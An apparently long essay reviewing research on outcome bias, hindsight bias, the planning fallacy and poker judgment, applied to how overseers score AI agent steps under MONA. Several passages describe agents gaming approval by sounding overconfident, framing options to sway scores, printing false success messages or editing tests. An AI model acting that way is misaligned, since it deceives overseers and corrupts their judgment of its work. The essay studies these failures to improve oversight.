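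Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original study have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 among 890 people in 2021, but smaller projects in 2024 and 2025 did not find the bias. Given the wider literature, the bias is probably real, though its size clearly varies with the task.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide it into three components:

- Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") is misremembering an earlier forecast.
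- Inevitability ("It had to happen") is the belief that events could not have gone differently.
- Foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is the belief that one could personally have predicted the result.

A developer can deal with memory distortion by storing the overseer's forecasts. The sense that the result was inevitable is harder to avoid, because an overseer who made no forecast has no record to check. Roese and Vohs argue that this sense grows when people find a simple story that explains the result. People can usually find several such stories for a failed software project, and they tend to stop at the first. The overseer may then blame a reasonable early choice that happened to come before the failure.

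### Seeing the answer in a blurred photograph

In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012) studied hindsight with a task that let them measure what people thought without knowing the answer. They showed 97 "performers" blurred photographs, half of which contained a person. The photographs slowly became clearer but stopped before they were sharp, and the performers judged how likely it was that each contained a person.

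Three groups of 20 "evaluators" then saw the same blurred photographs and estimated what share of the performers had reported a person. One group saw the sharp photograph first, another read whether the photograph contained a person, and a control group got no help. Evaluators earned more money for accurate estimates.

Suppose one photograph contained a person and another did not, but half of the performers reported a person in each. An accurate evaluator would answer 50% for both. But evaluators who had seen the sharp versions gave estimates about 35 percentage points higher for photographs with a person than for equally difficult ones without. The gap was 18 points for evaluators who had only read the answer and 8 points for the control group. Knowing the answer and seeing the sharp version both seem to have made the blurred image look more obvious.

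Wu and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of new participants. Among photographs that contained a person, the bias was larger when performers and evaluators had looked at different places. They found no such relationship for photographs without a person. Knowing the answer may therefore direct an evaluator's attention to the evidence for it, so that the evaluator never considers what misled everyone else.

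In a final experiment, 34 evaluators saw the performers' gaze as dots moving over the picture. For photographs with a person, their bias fell from 6.7 to 3.2 percentage points. In a comparison group that never saw the dots, it fell from 7.9 to 6.3. The evaluators who saw the dots did become significantly more accurate, but the difference between the two reductions in bias could easily be due to chance, so the method is promising but unproven.

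Simpler ways of reducing hindsight bias have a poor record. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which warning people about the bias, or giving them repeated practice with feedback, did not reduce it. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently, and consider this consistently effective. Wu and colleagues are more sceptical, counting 18 questions on which researchers tried it, with a significant reduction in bias on 10 and a significant increase on 2. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

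People can correct for hindsight under some conditions. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it an average probability of 59% when told to judge with hindsight. The same people lowered it to 49% when then told to judge from foresight. Part of the bias may therefore come from how people understand the question. Still, withholding the result from an overseer is more dependable than asking them to ignore it.

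### Whether professionals are immune

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, but physicians showed the same bias. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings of appropriate care by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

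Experience may reduce outcome bias somewhat. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liaw and colleagues on medical decisions, in which the bias was weaker among more senior staff. They also describe an experiment in which reviewers for scientific journals received one of two invented manuscripts with identical methods. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version that reported a positive result.

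*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the game was close. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so the coach has almost no reason to treat the two games differently.

In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the goalpost. Players have almost no control over whether these shots bounce in or out. Gauriot and Page compared shots taken from similar places on the pitch and found that players whose shots went in received better ratings. The lucky goals also influenced managers' decisions about the players. This violates Holmström's informativeness principle, because the bounce reveals almost nothing about what the player did.

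The evidence on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, while Guilbault and colleagues found no relationship. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which skilled baseball players were better than novices at remembering where they had predicted a simulated ball would land. Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise protects people from the bias only where feedback is clear and frequent. A software engineer who judges small code changes may get such feedback, but someone who judges year-long research plans does not.

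### When a result is good evidence

A critic could reply that judging decisions by their results is often sensible. Baron and Hershey made this point themselves in 1988 and returned to it in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992). The decision maker may have known things the judge doesn't, and the result can reveal some of them. Evidence that people use outcomes is therefore not enough to show a bias.

For example, suppose an overseer cannot tell whether an agent checked its work before changing a program. Half of all changes are careful and half are careless. A careful change passes a reliable test 90% of the time, and a careless one passes 50% of the time. If the change passes, the chance that it was careful rises from 50% to

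0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) = 64%

If it fails, the chance drops to 17%. An overseer who ignored the test would lose good evidence. But an overseer who had watched the agent make every check would learn nothing more from the test about how careful the agent had been.

Results can also improve future forecasts. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where drawing a red card is a reason to expect more. With an ordinary deck, if each card is returned and the deck reshuffled, a draw doesn't help predict the next one. Roese and Vohs similarly distinguish between using new knowledge to plan what to do next, which is sensible, and using it to blame someone who couldn't have had it.

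Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, disputed that judgments by outcomes need this defence, and replied that Hershey and Baron's argument relies on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. That fallacy would be to reason that because bad decisions lead to bad results, a bad result must come from a bad decision. This is invalid as a strict deduction, but a bad result is still evidence against a decision when bad decisions produce bad results more often than good ones do. The calculation above shows how strong that evidence is. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias.

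The objection is therefore strongest when an agent knows much more than its overseer, which is likely to become common as AI systems become more capable. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision makers want to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A test is good evidence about an agent that writes persuasive but false explanations, unless the agent can edit the test. MONA was designed for cases where the agent can tamper with the result.

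### What an overseer of single steps still sees

MONA's overseer scores each step without seeing its later results, so outcome bias and hindsight bias about those results cannot affect the score. This is an inference from experiments in which people judged physicians, gambles and photographs. The original paper's argument for MONA is based on the agent's incentives, not the overseer's psychology.

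The protection is incomplete, because an overseer who scores step five normally knows how steps one to four turned out. The overseer needs some of this knowledge, since judging a repair requires knowing what is broken. But it also lets luck in the earlier steps influence the overseer's forecast.

Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment resembles this situation. People imagined that a fellow student twice chose a deck of cards for both of them, and that a red card won each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. After two wins, 18 of 56 people became more willing to let the student make the next choices and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The difference appeared even when the losing student had chosen better, by leaving the unknown deck after it produced a black card.

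Knowing one result can also distort forecasts of the next. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that people who learned the result of an experiment's first trial were more confident that later trials would match it than people who only imagined that result. Chen and colleagues replicated the finding with 608 people in 2021 and measured an effect size of 0.40.

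Such errors harm training when they change which next step scores highest. Suppose step four runs a test that fails half the time for reasons unrelated to the code, and the overseer knows this. At step five the agent can continue with its design, which is worth 60 points, or start again, which is worth 50. If the overseer adds 15 points to continuing after a pass and subtracts 15 after a failure, continuing scores 75 after a pass but only 45 after a failure, which is less than starting again. The agent then learns to abandon a sound design after every unlucky test, as the basketball coaches changed their strategy after narrow losses.

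The agent can learn to respond to the overseer's bias after an unlucky test, but under MONA it gains nothing by staging an impressive result at step four to raise its approval at step five.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could also see the immediate consequence of an action before scoring it. This makes the score better informed, but it brings back outcome bias for that consequence. If an agent runs a command that deletes the wrong file, the deletion is probably good evidence that the command was careless. If it sends a request to a server that fails at random, the failure is weak evidence about the decision, but an overseer may mark the decision down anyway. The agent could also gain from a single-step hack that makes the immediate consequence look better than it is, such as a command that prints a false success message.

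An overseer can have hindsight before the agent acts. An overseer who has the correct solution to a programming problem is in the same position as the evaluators who saw the sharp photograph first. The bug looks obvious, so the overseer may give a low score to a sensible search in the wrong file and a high score to a lucky guess in the right one. Hiding later results does not prevent this, because the overseer already knows the answer.

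## Judging plans before the result is known

An overseer who knows neither the result nor the right answer still has to imagine how a plan will turn out, and an imagined success can sway people much as a real one does. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people pay more for the same improvement in their chances of success when success is already likely. A manager with this bias would spend more on leaflets for a shop that will probably do well anyway than on equally helpful leaflets for a shop in trouble.

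Lewis and Simmons argue that people anticipate their own outcome bias. They expect to feel better about spending money if success follows, even if the spending did not cause it, so they prefer to spend when success is likely. The bias mainly affects costly choices, because people rarely feel a need to justify saving money.

Lewis and Simmons had confidently predicted the opposite, since going from 10% to 20% doubles a person's chances, unlike going from 80% to 90%. A pilot study contradicted their prediction. They then ran nine experiments, recording the analysis plan for each in advance.

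### Paying for success that is already likely

In the first study, 403 people online imagined that they had free tickets in a raffle for a $200 gift card and bought ten more for $10. The winning number was always 50, so people who started with tickets 1 to 60 won and people who started with tickets 1 to 30 lost. The extra tickets didn't change the result for either group. On a scale from 1 to 7, the winners rated the purchase 4.59 on average and the losers 3.18, although both groups had paid $10 to raise their expected winnings by $20. The winners also started with better chances, so this study alone can't separate the effect of winning from the effect of having been likely to win.

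In the second study, 158 people in a laboratory decided whether to type "ab" many times to improve their chances in 15 draws for real prizes, one of which Lewis and Simmons then carried out. Typing it 110 times would raise some people's chance of winning a $5 gift card from 3% to 15%, and other people's from 85% to 97%. The odds of agreeing to type were about 3.5 times as high when people's chances were already good. In a later study of imaginary but more realistic decisions, such as whether to hire an expensive lawyer, the odds were only about 1.5 times as high.

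The seventh study, with 140 people and real money, tested one possible explanation, that people are simply more sensitive to differences between high probabilities. Participants said how much they would pay to raise their chance of a prize from 91% to 97%, for example, or from 3% to 9%. They also said how much they would pay to enter a separate draw at each of those four chances. When asked about the improvements directly, they offered an average of 45 cents more for the improvement at high odds than for the one at low odds. When Lewis and Simmons instead valued each improvement as the difference between its two entry prices, the improvement at high odds was worth only 6 cents more, a difference that could be due to chance.

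The eighth study measured outcome bias in 373 people and tested whether it correlated with the preference for improving good chances. In one scenario, a start-up could add a service that did not fit its business plan to attract an investor. Participants said how likely they would be to do this if it raised the chance of investment from 5% to 12%, or from 88% to 95%. They also said how they would feel about the decision if the investor agreed and if the investor refused. People whose feelings depended most on the result had the strongest preference for improving good chances, and people whose feelings did not depend on it had no such preference. This supports the theory, although a correlation between answers in the same survey can't prove that one causes the other.

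All nine studies come from the same two researchers, so the finding still needs independent confirmation.

### From payments to approval

Lewis and Simmons describe the bias with a formula:

willingness to invest = (1 − w) × improvement in expected value + w × final expected value

The expected value is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the final prospects count. In their example, w is 0.2 and the prize is $10. Raising the chance of winning by ten percentage points adds $1 to the expected value, whatever the starting chance. But a person would pay up to 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60 to go from 80% to 90%, and up to 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $2 = $1.20 to go from 10% to 20%.

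The final expected value is the starting value plus the improvement, so the formula simplifies to

willingness to invest = improvement + w × starting expected value

Forward-looking approval should measure only the improvement. Lewis and Simmons's participants made choices for themselves instead of scoring other people's plans, so applying the formula to an overseer is an extrapolation, but it gives clear predictions.

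If an agent chooses between two steps of equal cost in the same state, the extra term is the same for both, so the overseer still ranks them correctly. The bias matters when the agent could also do nothing, because a free option gets little or none of the extra term.

For example, suppose a successful project is worth 100 points. A coding agent could run another round of checks, which would raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points but use computing time worth 5 points. The checks have an expected loss of 3 points, so the agent should skip them. The table shows how an overseer with w = 0.2 would score them.

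| Chance of success before the checks | True value of the checks | Extra term | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| 50% | −3 | +10 | +7 |
| 90% | −3 | +18 | +15 |

Skipping the checks scores 0, so the overseer correctly rejects checks when the project is in serious trouble but approves them whenever the chance of success is above 15%. An agent trained on these scores would learn to add unnecessary work to projects that are going well.

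The real effect could be much smaller. Lewis and Simmons chose 0.2 as an illustration and did not measure it. They also suggest that w falls to zero as the improvement does, since people would otherwise pay a lot for almost nothing. If so, the bias would not support an endless series of useless checks. It may also be weaker in overseers, because it depends on how people expect to feel once they know the result. An overseer who will never learn the result and pays none of the cost has less reason to consider that feeling than one who must later defend the project's budget.

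The seventh study also suggests a remedy. A developer could separately ask the overseer for the chance of success with the step and the chance without it, then subtract the second from the first. The difference would be noisier than a single forecast, but noise harms training less than systematic error does.

### Plans that leave out delays

The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go according to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. The students who finished had expected to take 34 days on average but took 56. Fewer than half of all the students finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

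In a second study, students were 74% certain on average that they would finish a piece of academic work by the time they had predicted, but only 37% of them did. Buehler and colleagues then asked another group to think aloud while making such predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% were about past experiences and 3% were about problems that might come up.

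The students were neglecting the base rate, which is how often similar projects have turned out a certain way in the past. An overseer who judges a plan only by how convincing it is makes the same mistake. Suppose 30% of similar projects finish on time. Of those that do, 80% had a convincing plan, but so did 60% of those that finished late. The chance that a project with a convincing plan finishes on time is then

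(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 36%

The convincing plan should raise the overseer's forecast only from 30% to 36%.

Thinking about the past doesn't automatically correct the fallacy. In a fourth study, students who recalled how they had done on earlier assignments were still too optimistic about a new one. The average bias almost disappeared when students also had to describe how the new assignment could end up taking as long as usual. But their individual forecasts were no more accurate, because some students had become too pessimistic.

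An overseer usually judges someone else's plan, however, and people may be too pessimistic about other people's plans. In a fifth study, 123 observers predicted when students from the fourth study would finish an assignment. The students had expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers thought about possible problems much more often than the students did. They also relied more on the students' past performance, which was misleading because the students finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic when a project goes worse than previous ones.

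The planning fallacy is therefore most likely to affect an overseer who helped write the plan or who accepts the agent's schedule. This overseer would overrate ambitious plans that leave no time for delays. An independent overseer might instead be too hard on long projects, since the observers' forecasts exceeded the students' by about four days when the deadline was two weeks away but by only a day and a half when it was one week away.

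The evidence that people underestimate their own completion times is strong. *Backward planning* cites studies of many kinds of personal, academic and work-related tasks. It also reports four experiments in which people predicted longer times when they planned backwards from the finished task. The evidence on observers is weaker because here it comes from a single assignment that took about an hour.

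### Confident and detailed plans

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This can be reasonable, since people who know more are often more certain. But in experiments by Price and Stone (2004), people comparing two fictional financial analysts tended to prefer the one who made more extreme forecasts, even though that analyst was more overconfident.

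Suppose two agents propose plans that each succeed 70% of the time, but one agent estimates a 70% chance of success and the other estimates 95%. An overseer who believes both will overrate the second agent's plans by 25 points. Anyone who saw the results of 100 of the second agent's plans would notice the problem, because about 30 would fail instead of 5. Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that people trusted a confident witness more than a hesitant one until they learned that both had made a mistake, and then they trusted the hesitant witness more.

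Under forward-looking approval, the overseer judges a plan without seeing the results that would expose an overconfident agent. Unless someone separately compares the agent's forecasts with what happened, the overseer will keep giving too much approval to plans that the agent presents as certain to succeed, and the agent can learn to sound confident.

Detail can mislead an overseer in a similar way. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. In an experiment that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this break would follow. The second group gave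 higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a break would also count as a break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

Plans are vulnerable to the conjunction fallacy because each added step can make the story more convincing while giving the plan another way to fail. If a plan has ten necessary steps, and each works 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole plan works only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An overseer who finds every step plausible may give it a much higher score. The fallacy therefore favours plans that depend on a long series of particular events. This doesn't justify marking down all detail, since a plan that explains what to do if step three fails is longer but also more likely to work.

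Psychologists have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times, although it is often weaker when they ask participants how many cases out of 100 fit each description. Most of these experiments used short stories about people or events, so they are good evidence that detail can make a forecast seem more probable, but weaker evidence of how much it would raise an overseer's score for a software plan.

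### Acting and leaving things alone

An overseer often has to compare a plan that changes something with one that leaves it alone. Sunderrajan and Albarracín (2021), in *Are actions better than inactions?*, asked people to imagine an act so trivial that they had little reason to like or dislike it. In the first of four preregistered experiments, 465 people imagined either flipping a switch or not flipping it. When the description mentioned no consequences, people rated flipping the switch 5.40 out of 7 on average and not flipping it 4.34, a large effect (0.94). The effect size was 0.91 among students who imagined pressing a button and 0.84 in a nationally representative sample of Americans.

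In the final experiment, 141 people chose between selecting a button themselves and checking whether it was already selected. More than three quarters chose to select it, but they did not enjoy the task significantly more than those who chose to check.

Sunderrajan and Albarracín conclude that people prefer action mainly because they assume it will have good results. Their evidence is that the preference changed when people knew the consequences. In the first experiment, the effect size of this preference fell to 0.50 when flipping a switch and leaving it alone both saved energy, and to nearly zero when both wasted it.

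An overseer with this preference would give too much approval to unnecessary activity with vague benefits, such as rewriting a program that already works. The result held in three experiments, but one team ran them all in the United States, using imaginary acts with almost nothing at stake.

Omission bias works in the opposite direction. It is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal or greater harm caused by failing to act. In 1990, Ritov and Baron found that many people were reluctant to vaccinate a child if the vaccine could kill the child, even when the disease was more likely to. Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples in 2022 and found an average effect size of 0.45. The effect was stronger for moral judgments and blame than for decisions.

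For example, suppose a repair has a 1% chance of destroying a company's data, while leaving the fault alone has a 3% chance. An overseer with omission bias might give the higher score to leaving it alone. The agent would then learn to wait or hand the problem to someone else when it should act.

These two biases are unlikely to cancel each other out, because they apply in different situations. The preference for action appears when people have no particular harm in mind, and omission bias appears when they do. How a choice is described can therefore determine which option people prefer. Sunderrajan and Albarracín cite a 2011 experiment in which people imagined having cancer and chose between surgery and watchful waiting. They preferred surgery only when the description warned that the cancer might spread during the wait and make surgery impossible, and waiting became more popular when it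 said that surgery would remain possible later. An agent that describes the options to its overseer can influence the score in the same way without changing the plan.

### Choosing between plans written by AI

Most of this evidence comes from people judging raffles, assignments and invented stories. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested something much closer to forward-looking approval. They gave 126 people 300 mathematics and trivia questions, each with two plans written by language models from 2024. Before working on a question, people predicted which plan would help them answer it more quickly and accurately. They then tried to answer it using one of the two plans, chosen at random.

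The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. AI raters did little better. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan 59% of the time in mathematics and 56% in trivia, and six reward models scored between 51% and 60%.

Some mistakes came from preferring plans that looked orderly or familiar. In one mathematics question, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer. The alternative was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. In another question, people had to work out how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game. Most preferred a plan that started with her total points for the season, but only 30% of the people who used it answered correctly at the first attempt. Everyone who used the other plan, which started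 with her points per game, got the right answer.

Other problems were hard to foresee. Under one trivia plan, people would find the answer with a single web search. This looked efficient, but the search tool returned an irrelevant page. A plan with two simpler searches worked every time.

Balepur and colleagues also checked whether simple features of the plans, such as length and how much of the question's wording they repeated, could predict people's preferences. These features explained about 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences and 37% to 58% in the AI raters' preferences, but at most 5% in how much the plans helped people.

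In trivia, people preferred plans with fewer steps, and those plans tended to help more, while AI raters preferred plans with more steps. The conjunction fallacy would predict the AI raters' preference, although Balepur and colleagues did not test for that fallacy. An AI overseer may therefore need different corrections from a human one.

The accuracy figures probably understate the raters' ability somewhat. Only about seven people tried each plan on average, so luck sometimes decided which plan in a pair counted as more helpful, which pulls even a good rater's score towards 50%. Across thousands of attempts, Balepur and colleagues also found that people were about as fast and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen. Either people could not tell which plan would help them, or the two plans in most pairs were about equally good.

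## What poker shows about judging decisions under luck

To find out whether someone judged a plan well, researchers usually have to wait for the result, which depends partly on luck. In poker, they can often calculate from the cards and bets how good a choice was. Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues (2020), in *Poker as a Domain of Expertise*, argue that this, along with the game's mix of clear rules, chance and hidden information, makes poker a good setting for studying judgment.

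The most popular version of poker is Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer then turns up as many as five cards that everyone shares. Between these deals, players bet on having the best five-card hand. A player who doesn't want to match a bet can fold, which means giving up the hand and any money they have already put in the pot.

### A good call that loses

Suppose a player can either fold or pay $100 to match an opponent's last bet, which players describe as calling. The final pot would be $250, and the player has an 80% chance of winning it. On average, calling is worth

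0.8 × $250 − $100 = $100

Folding is worth nothing, so the player should call. But one time in five the player loses $100, and a rater who looked only at that result would think the decision was a mistake. An overseer who scores the decision before the last cards appear can't make this error. The overseer also doesn't need a precise forecast. Calling is right whenever the chance of winning is above 40%, so an overseer who estimated that chance at 55% would undervalue the call but still prefer it to folding.

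Poker players use "resulting" to mean outcome bias, or judging a decision too much by how it turned out. Annie Duke, who won over $4 million at poker after studying psychology in graduate school, explains the term in Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017). She argues that a chess player who loses has almost certainly made a bad move and can look for it, but a poker player can lose a hand after playing it perfectly. She would draw conclusions about a driver who had 15 accidents in a year, but not about a driver who had one.

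According to Duke, great players who want advice on a hand describe it up to the decision and leave out the result. They may also leave out what they chose. MONA's overseer doesn't see the later results either, but has to see the choice to score it. Duke's account comes from long experience and doesn't measure how often professionals judge by results or how much her remedy helps.

### Estimating the chances before the result

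Liley and Rakow (2010), in *Probability estimation in poker*, asked 69 moderately experienced players to estimate, early in a hand, their chance of finishing with the best cards. The players judged this well, though nobody can calculate it exactly in their head. For more than five-sixths of them, the correlation between the player's estimates and the true probabilities was above 0.8, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. When Liley and Rakow averaged the players' estimates for each hand, the correlation rose to 0.96.

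Averaging removes noise but not the errors that players share. They slightly overestimated their chances, mainly when the true chance was below 70%. They also gave a little too much weight to their own two cards and too little to the number of opponents. If a hand had an 85% chance of beating any one opponent, and these chances were independent, it would beat all five opponents only 44% of the time. An overseer might similarly focus on a plan's strengths and forget how many other people or programs could upset it.

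Linnet, Gebauer and colleagues (2010), in *Experienced poker players differ from inexperienced poker players in estimation bias*, compared experienced players with beginners on 50 hands, each against one simulated opponent. The experienced players estimated their chances of winning more accurately, but they overestimated their chances by 6.6 percentage points on the hands they chose to play, while the beginners underestimated theirs by 6.5 points. The study had only five experienced players, all men, and four beginners, all women, so it is weak evidence about players in general.

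Choosing alone could produce such an overestimate. A player who overrates some hands and underrates others will tend to play the ones they overrate. The same could happen when training selects the steps with the highest approval, since these will include many that the overseer happened to overrate.

In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test with 186 experts from an online forum for professional players and 82 people with little or no poker experience. Participants had a minute per question to estimate how often certain combinations would appear among three cards from a shuffled deck. The experts were clearly more accurate, and people with some experience did no better than people with none, but all three groups overestimated the rarest combinations and underestimated the most common ones.

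An overseer who overestimated small chances would approve too many long shots. A plan with a 2% chance of gaining 1,000 points is worth 20 points, but someone who thinks the chance is 5% would score it at 50.

Bridge players have to make a similar forecast in every deal. Two pairs of players first hold an auction, in which one player, the declarer, commits to winning a certain number of rounds, called the contract. In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren reported that expert players' forecasts of whether contracts would succeed were nearly perfectly calibrated, whereas amateurs were overconfident.

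*Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022) repeated the study with 190 amateurs at tournaments in Warsaw, who made 2,318 forecasts. Contracts that players considered nearly impossible succeeded about 40% of the time, while those they considered nearly certain succeeded only about 75% of the time. Rewarding accurate forecasts in two of the four tournaments made no difference, but the incentive was weak because only three players, chosen at random, could receive up to about €46 each. Declarers and their opponents made similar forecasts, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the errors.

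The harm such poor calibration would do in training depends on whether it comes from noise or systematic error, and the Warsaw figures don't show which. Noise alone could produce this pattern, because the most confident forecasts would mostly be ones that noise had pushed too high.

An overseer who knows the exact odds might still score plans badly. *Skewness Preferences*, a working paper on about 4.5 million choices by online poker players who knew the probabilities, reports a strong preference for skewed gambles, such as those with a small chance of a large win. The preference was strongest among experienced and unsuccessful players. Someone who plays for fun may enjoy such gambles, but an overseer with the same taste would overrate plans that resemble them.

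### Looking back on a finished hand

In *Domain Knowledge and Hindsight Bias among Poker Players*, Calvillo and Rutchick (2013) found that players who knew more about poker showed less hindsight bias when they tried to recall forecasts they had made before learning the result. Poker knowledge made no difference when players said what they would have forecast without knowing the result.

An overseer who grades someone else's plan after it has finished is usually in the hypothetical position, having made no forecast at the start and having to imagine one while already knowing the result. Subject knowledge helped only with recalling forecasts, which is unnecessary if the forecasts are stored.

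Calvillo and Rutchick think their results support the view that hindsight bias has separate components, like the three that Roese and Vohs describe. Knowledge could protect a player's memory without weakening the feeling that the result was obvious. But the findings are correlational, so some other difference between the players might explain them.

Expertise can make hindsight bias worse. In one experiment from Knoll and Arkes (2016), *The Effects of Expertise on the Hindsight Bias*, people read an essay about baseball and then tried to answer questions about it as if they hadn't read it. The more they knew about baseball, the worse they were at ignoring the essay. In another experiment, people saw questions along with the answers and estimated the chance that they would have known each answer. Hindsight bias was greater on subjects where they considered themselves more expert.

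In a third experiment, Knoll and Arkes tried to make people feel more expert than they were, but this had no effect on the bias. They concluded that expertise does harm by making people feel they know the answer, a feeling that probably comes only from naturally acquired expertise.

These results conflict less with the poker study than they seem to. Knoll and Arkes asked people to imagine not knowing something. The hypothetical version of the poker experiment did the same, and knowledge didn't help there either. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* also indicates that experience of a sport doesn't reliably protect against hindsight bias, since athletes' judgments of which team they had expected to win shifted once they knew the result of the match. Choosing expert overseers is therefore a poor substitute for hiding the result from them.

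### Playing after a big win or loss

An overseer who can't see later results still knows earlier ones, just as a poker player knows how earlier hands turned out. Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009), in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, found that experienced players typically change their style after winning or losing a big pot. Most notably, they play less cautiously after a big loss, apparently hoping for lucky cards that will win the money back. Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, also found that gains and losses affected frequent online players' willingness to take risks, even though these players had extensive experience calculating probabilities.

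The dealer shuffles between hands, so a player learns nothing about the next cards from a loss. The player may learn something about the opponents, who may also start to play differently, so some change of style could be sensible. But a player who takes a bad gamble just to get even is letting the loss distort their next decision.

An overseer could do the same after a failed step by approving a reckless attempt to rescue the project. The effect would probably be weaker than in poker, because the overseer hasn't lost any money. It would be more concerning if the overseer had recommended the project and felt responsible for it.

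### How many hands reveal the better player

A developer who relies on outcomes avoids these errors of judgment but needs enough results for luck to average out. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) measured how many hands this takes in online poker. Their data covered a year of play by more than 600,000 players and contained 456 million observations, each of one player in one hand.

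The researchers ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, accounting for how much each player's results varied. They then compared the winnings from randomly chosen hands that the best 1% and worst 1% played in the next six months. Using later hands matters because otherwise the same lucky cards could raise both a player's ranking and their winnings in the comparison.

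The middle column shows how often the better group was behind. The last column shows how often it would be behind if the skill gap were a tenth as large, calculated with the same amount of luck.

| Hands in each sample | Better group behind | Better group behind, with a tenth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 50% |
| 100 | 43% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 43% |

Potter van Loon and colleagues estimate that skill predominates over luck after about 1,500 hands of poker. They set the threshold at the better player winning 75% of comparisons, which is what would happen if skill decided half of them and a coin toss decided the rest. The best 1% of players reached this level against the worst 1% after 1,471 hands, which would take 19 to 25 hours at one table. For the best and worst 10%, it took 6,512 hands.

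The 1,500-hand figure therefore comes from a fairly easy comparison, between players from opposite ends of the ranking, and even then the worse player is still ahead a quarter of the time. The number of hands needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the players, so with a tenth of the gap it would take about 150,000 hands to reach the same 75%. A developer choosing between two good plans faces a problem closer to this second case.

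Luck can hide a player's skill for even longer. Palomäki and colleagues describe a simulation of 900 equally skilled players who each played 200,000 hands and should have won €6,000 on average. The luckiest won more than €15,000, and the unluckiest lost about €5,000. *Playing the Player* (2025), a report on a trial of a poker program, recommends playing at least 50,000 hands before drawing conclusions, because results over stretches of 10,000 hands varied widely.

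*Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) examines hands between professionals and the poker program DeepStack, and finds that chance events explain very little of the variation in profit per hand. Much also depends on the players' choices, including when they bluff. But a player can't control the cards or an opponent's choices, so the result of a single hand is still poor evidence of whether a decision was good.

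### Using forecasts to subtract luck

Poker researchers have found a way to use forecasts to reduce the effect of luck on a score without letting forecast errors bias the score. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed the method for comparing poker programs, which otherwise takes a very long time. For example, evaluating the program Libratus took four professionals 20 days.

The method estimates how much each chance event helped or hurt a player and subtracts that amount from the result. Suppose that in the $250 hand above, a single card decides the winner. A good card, which comes 80% of the time, leaves the player $150 ahead after paying for the call, and a bad card leaves the player $100 behind. Now suppose a crude forecasting program values the position at $90 after a good card and −$60 after a bad one. Both values are wrong. Before the card appears, the program's average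 value is

0.8 × $90 + 0.2 × (−$60) = $60

By this estimate, a good card brings $30 of good luck ($90 − $60) and a bad card brings $120 of bad luck. Subtracting the luck from the actual results gives $120 after a good card and $20 after a bad one. The average adjusted result is

0.8 × $120 + 0.2 × $20 = $100

This is exactly what the call is worth, even though the forecasts were wrong. The adjustments average to zero because the program compares its forecast for each card with its average forecast over all the cards that could have come. The gap between a good and a bad result falls from $250 to $100, so a researcher would need about a sixth as many hands for the same precision. With perfect forecasts, the adjusted result would be $100 every time.

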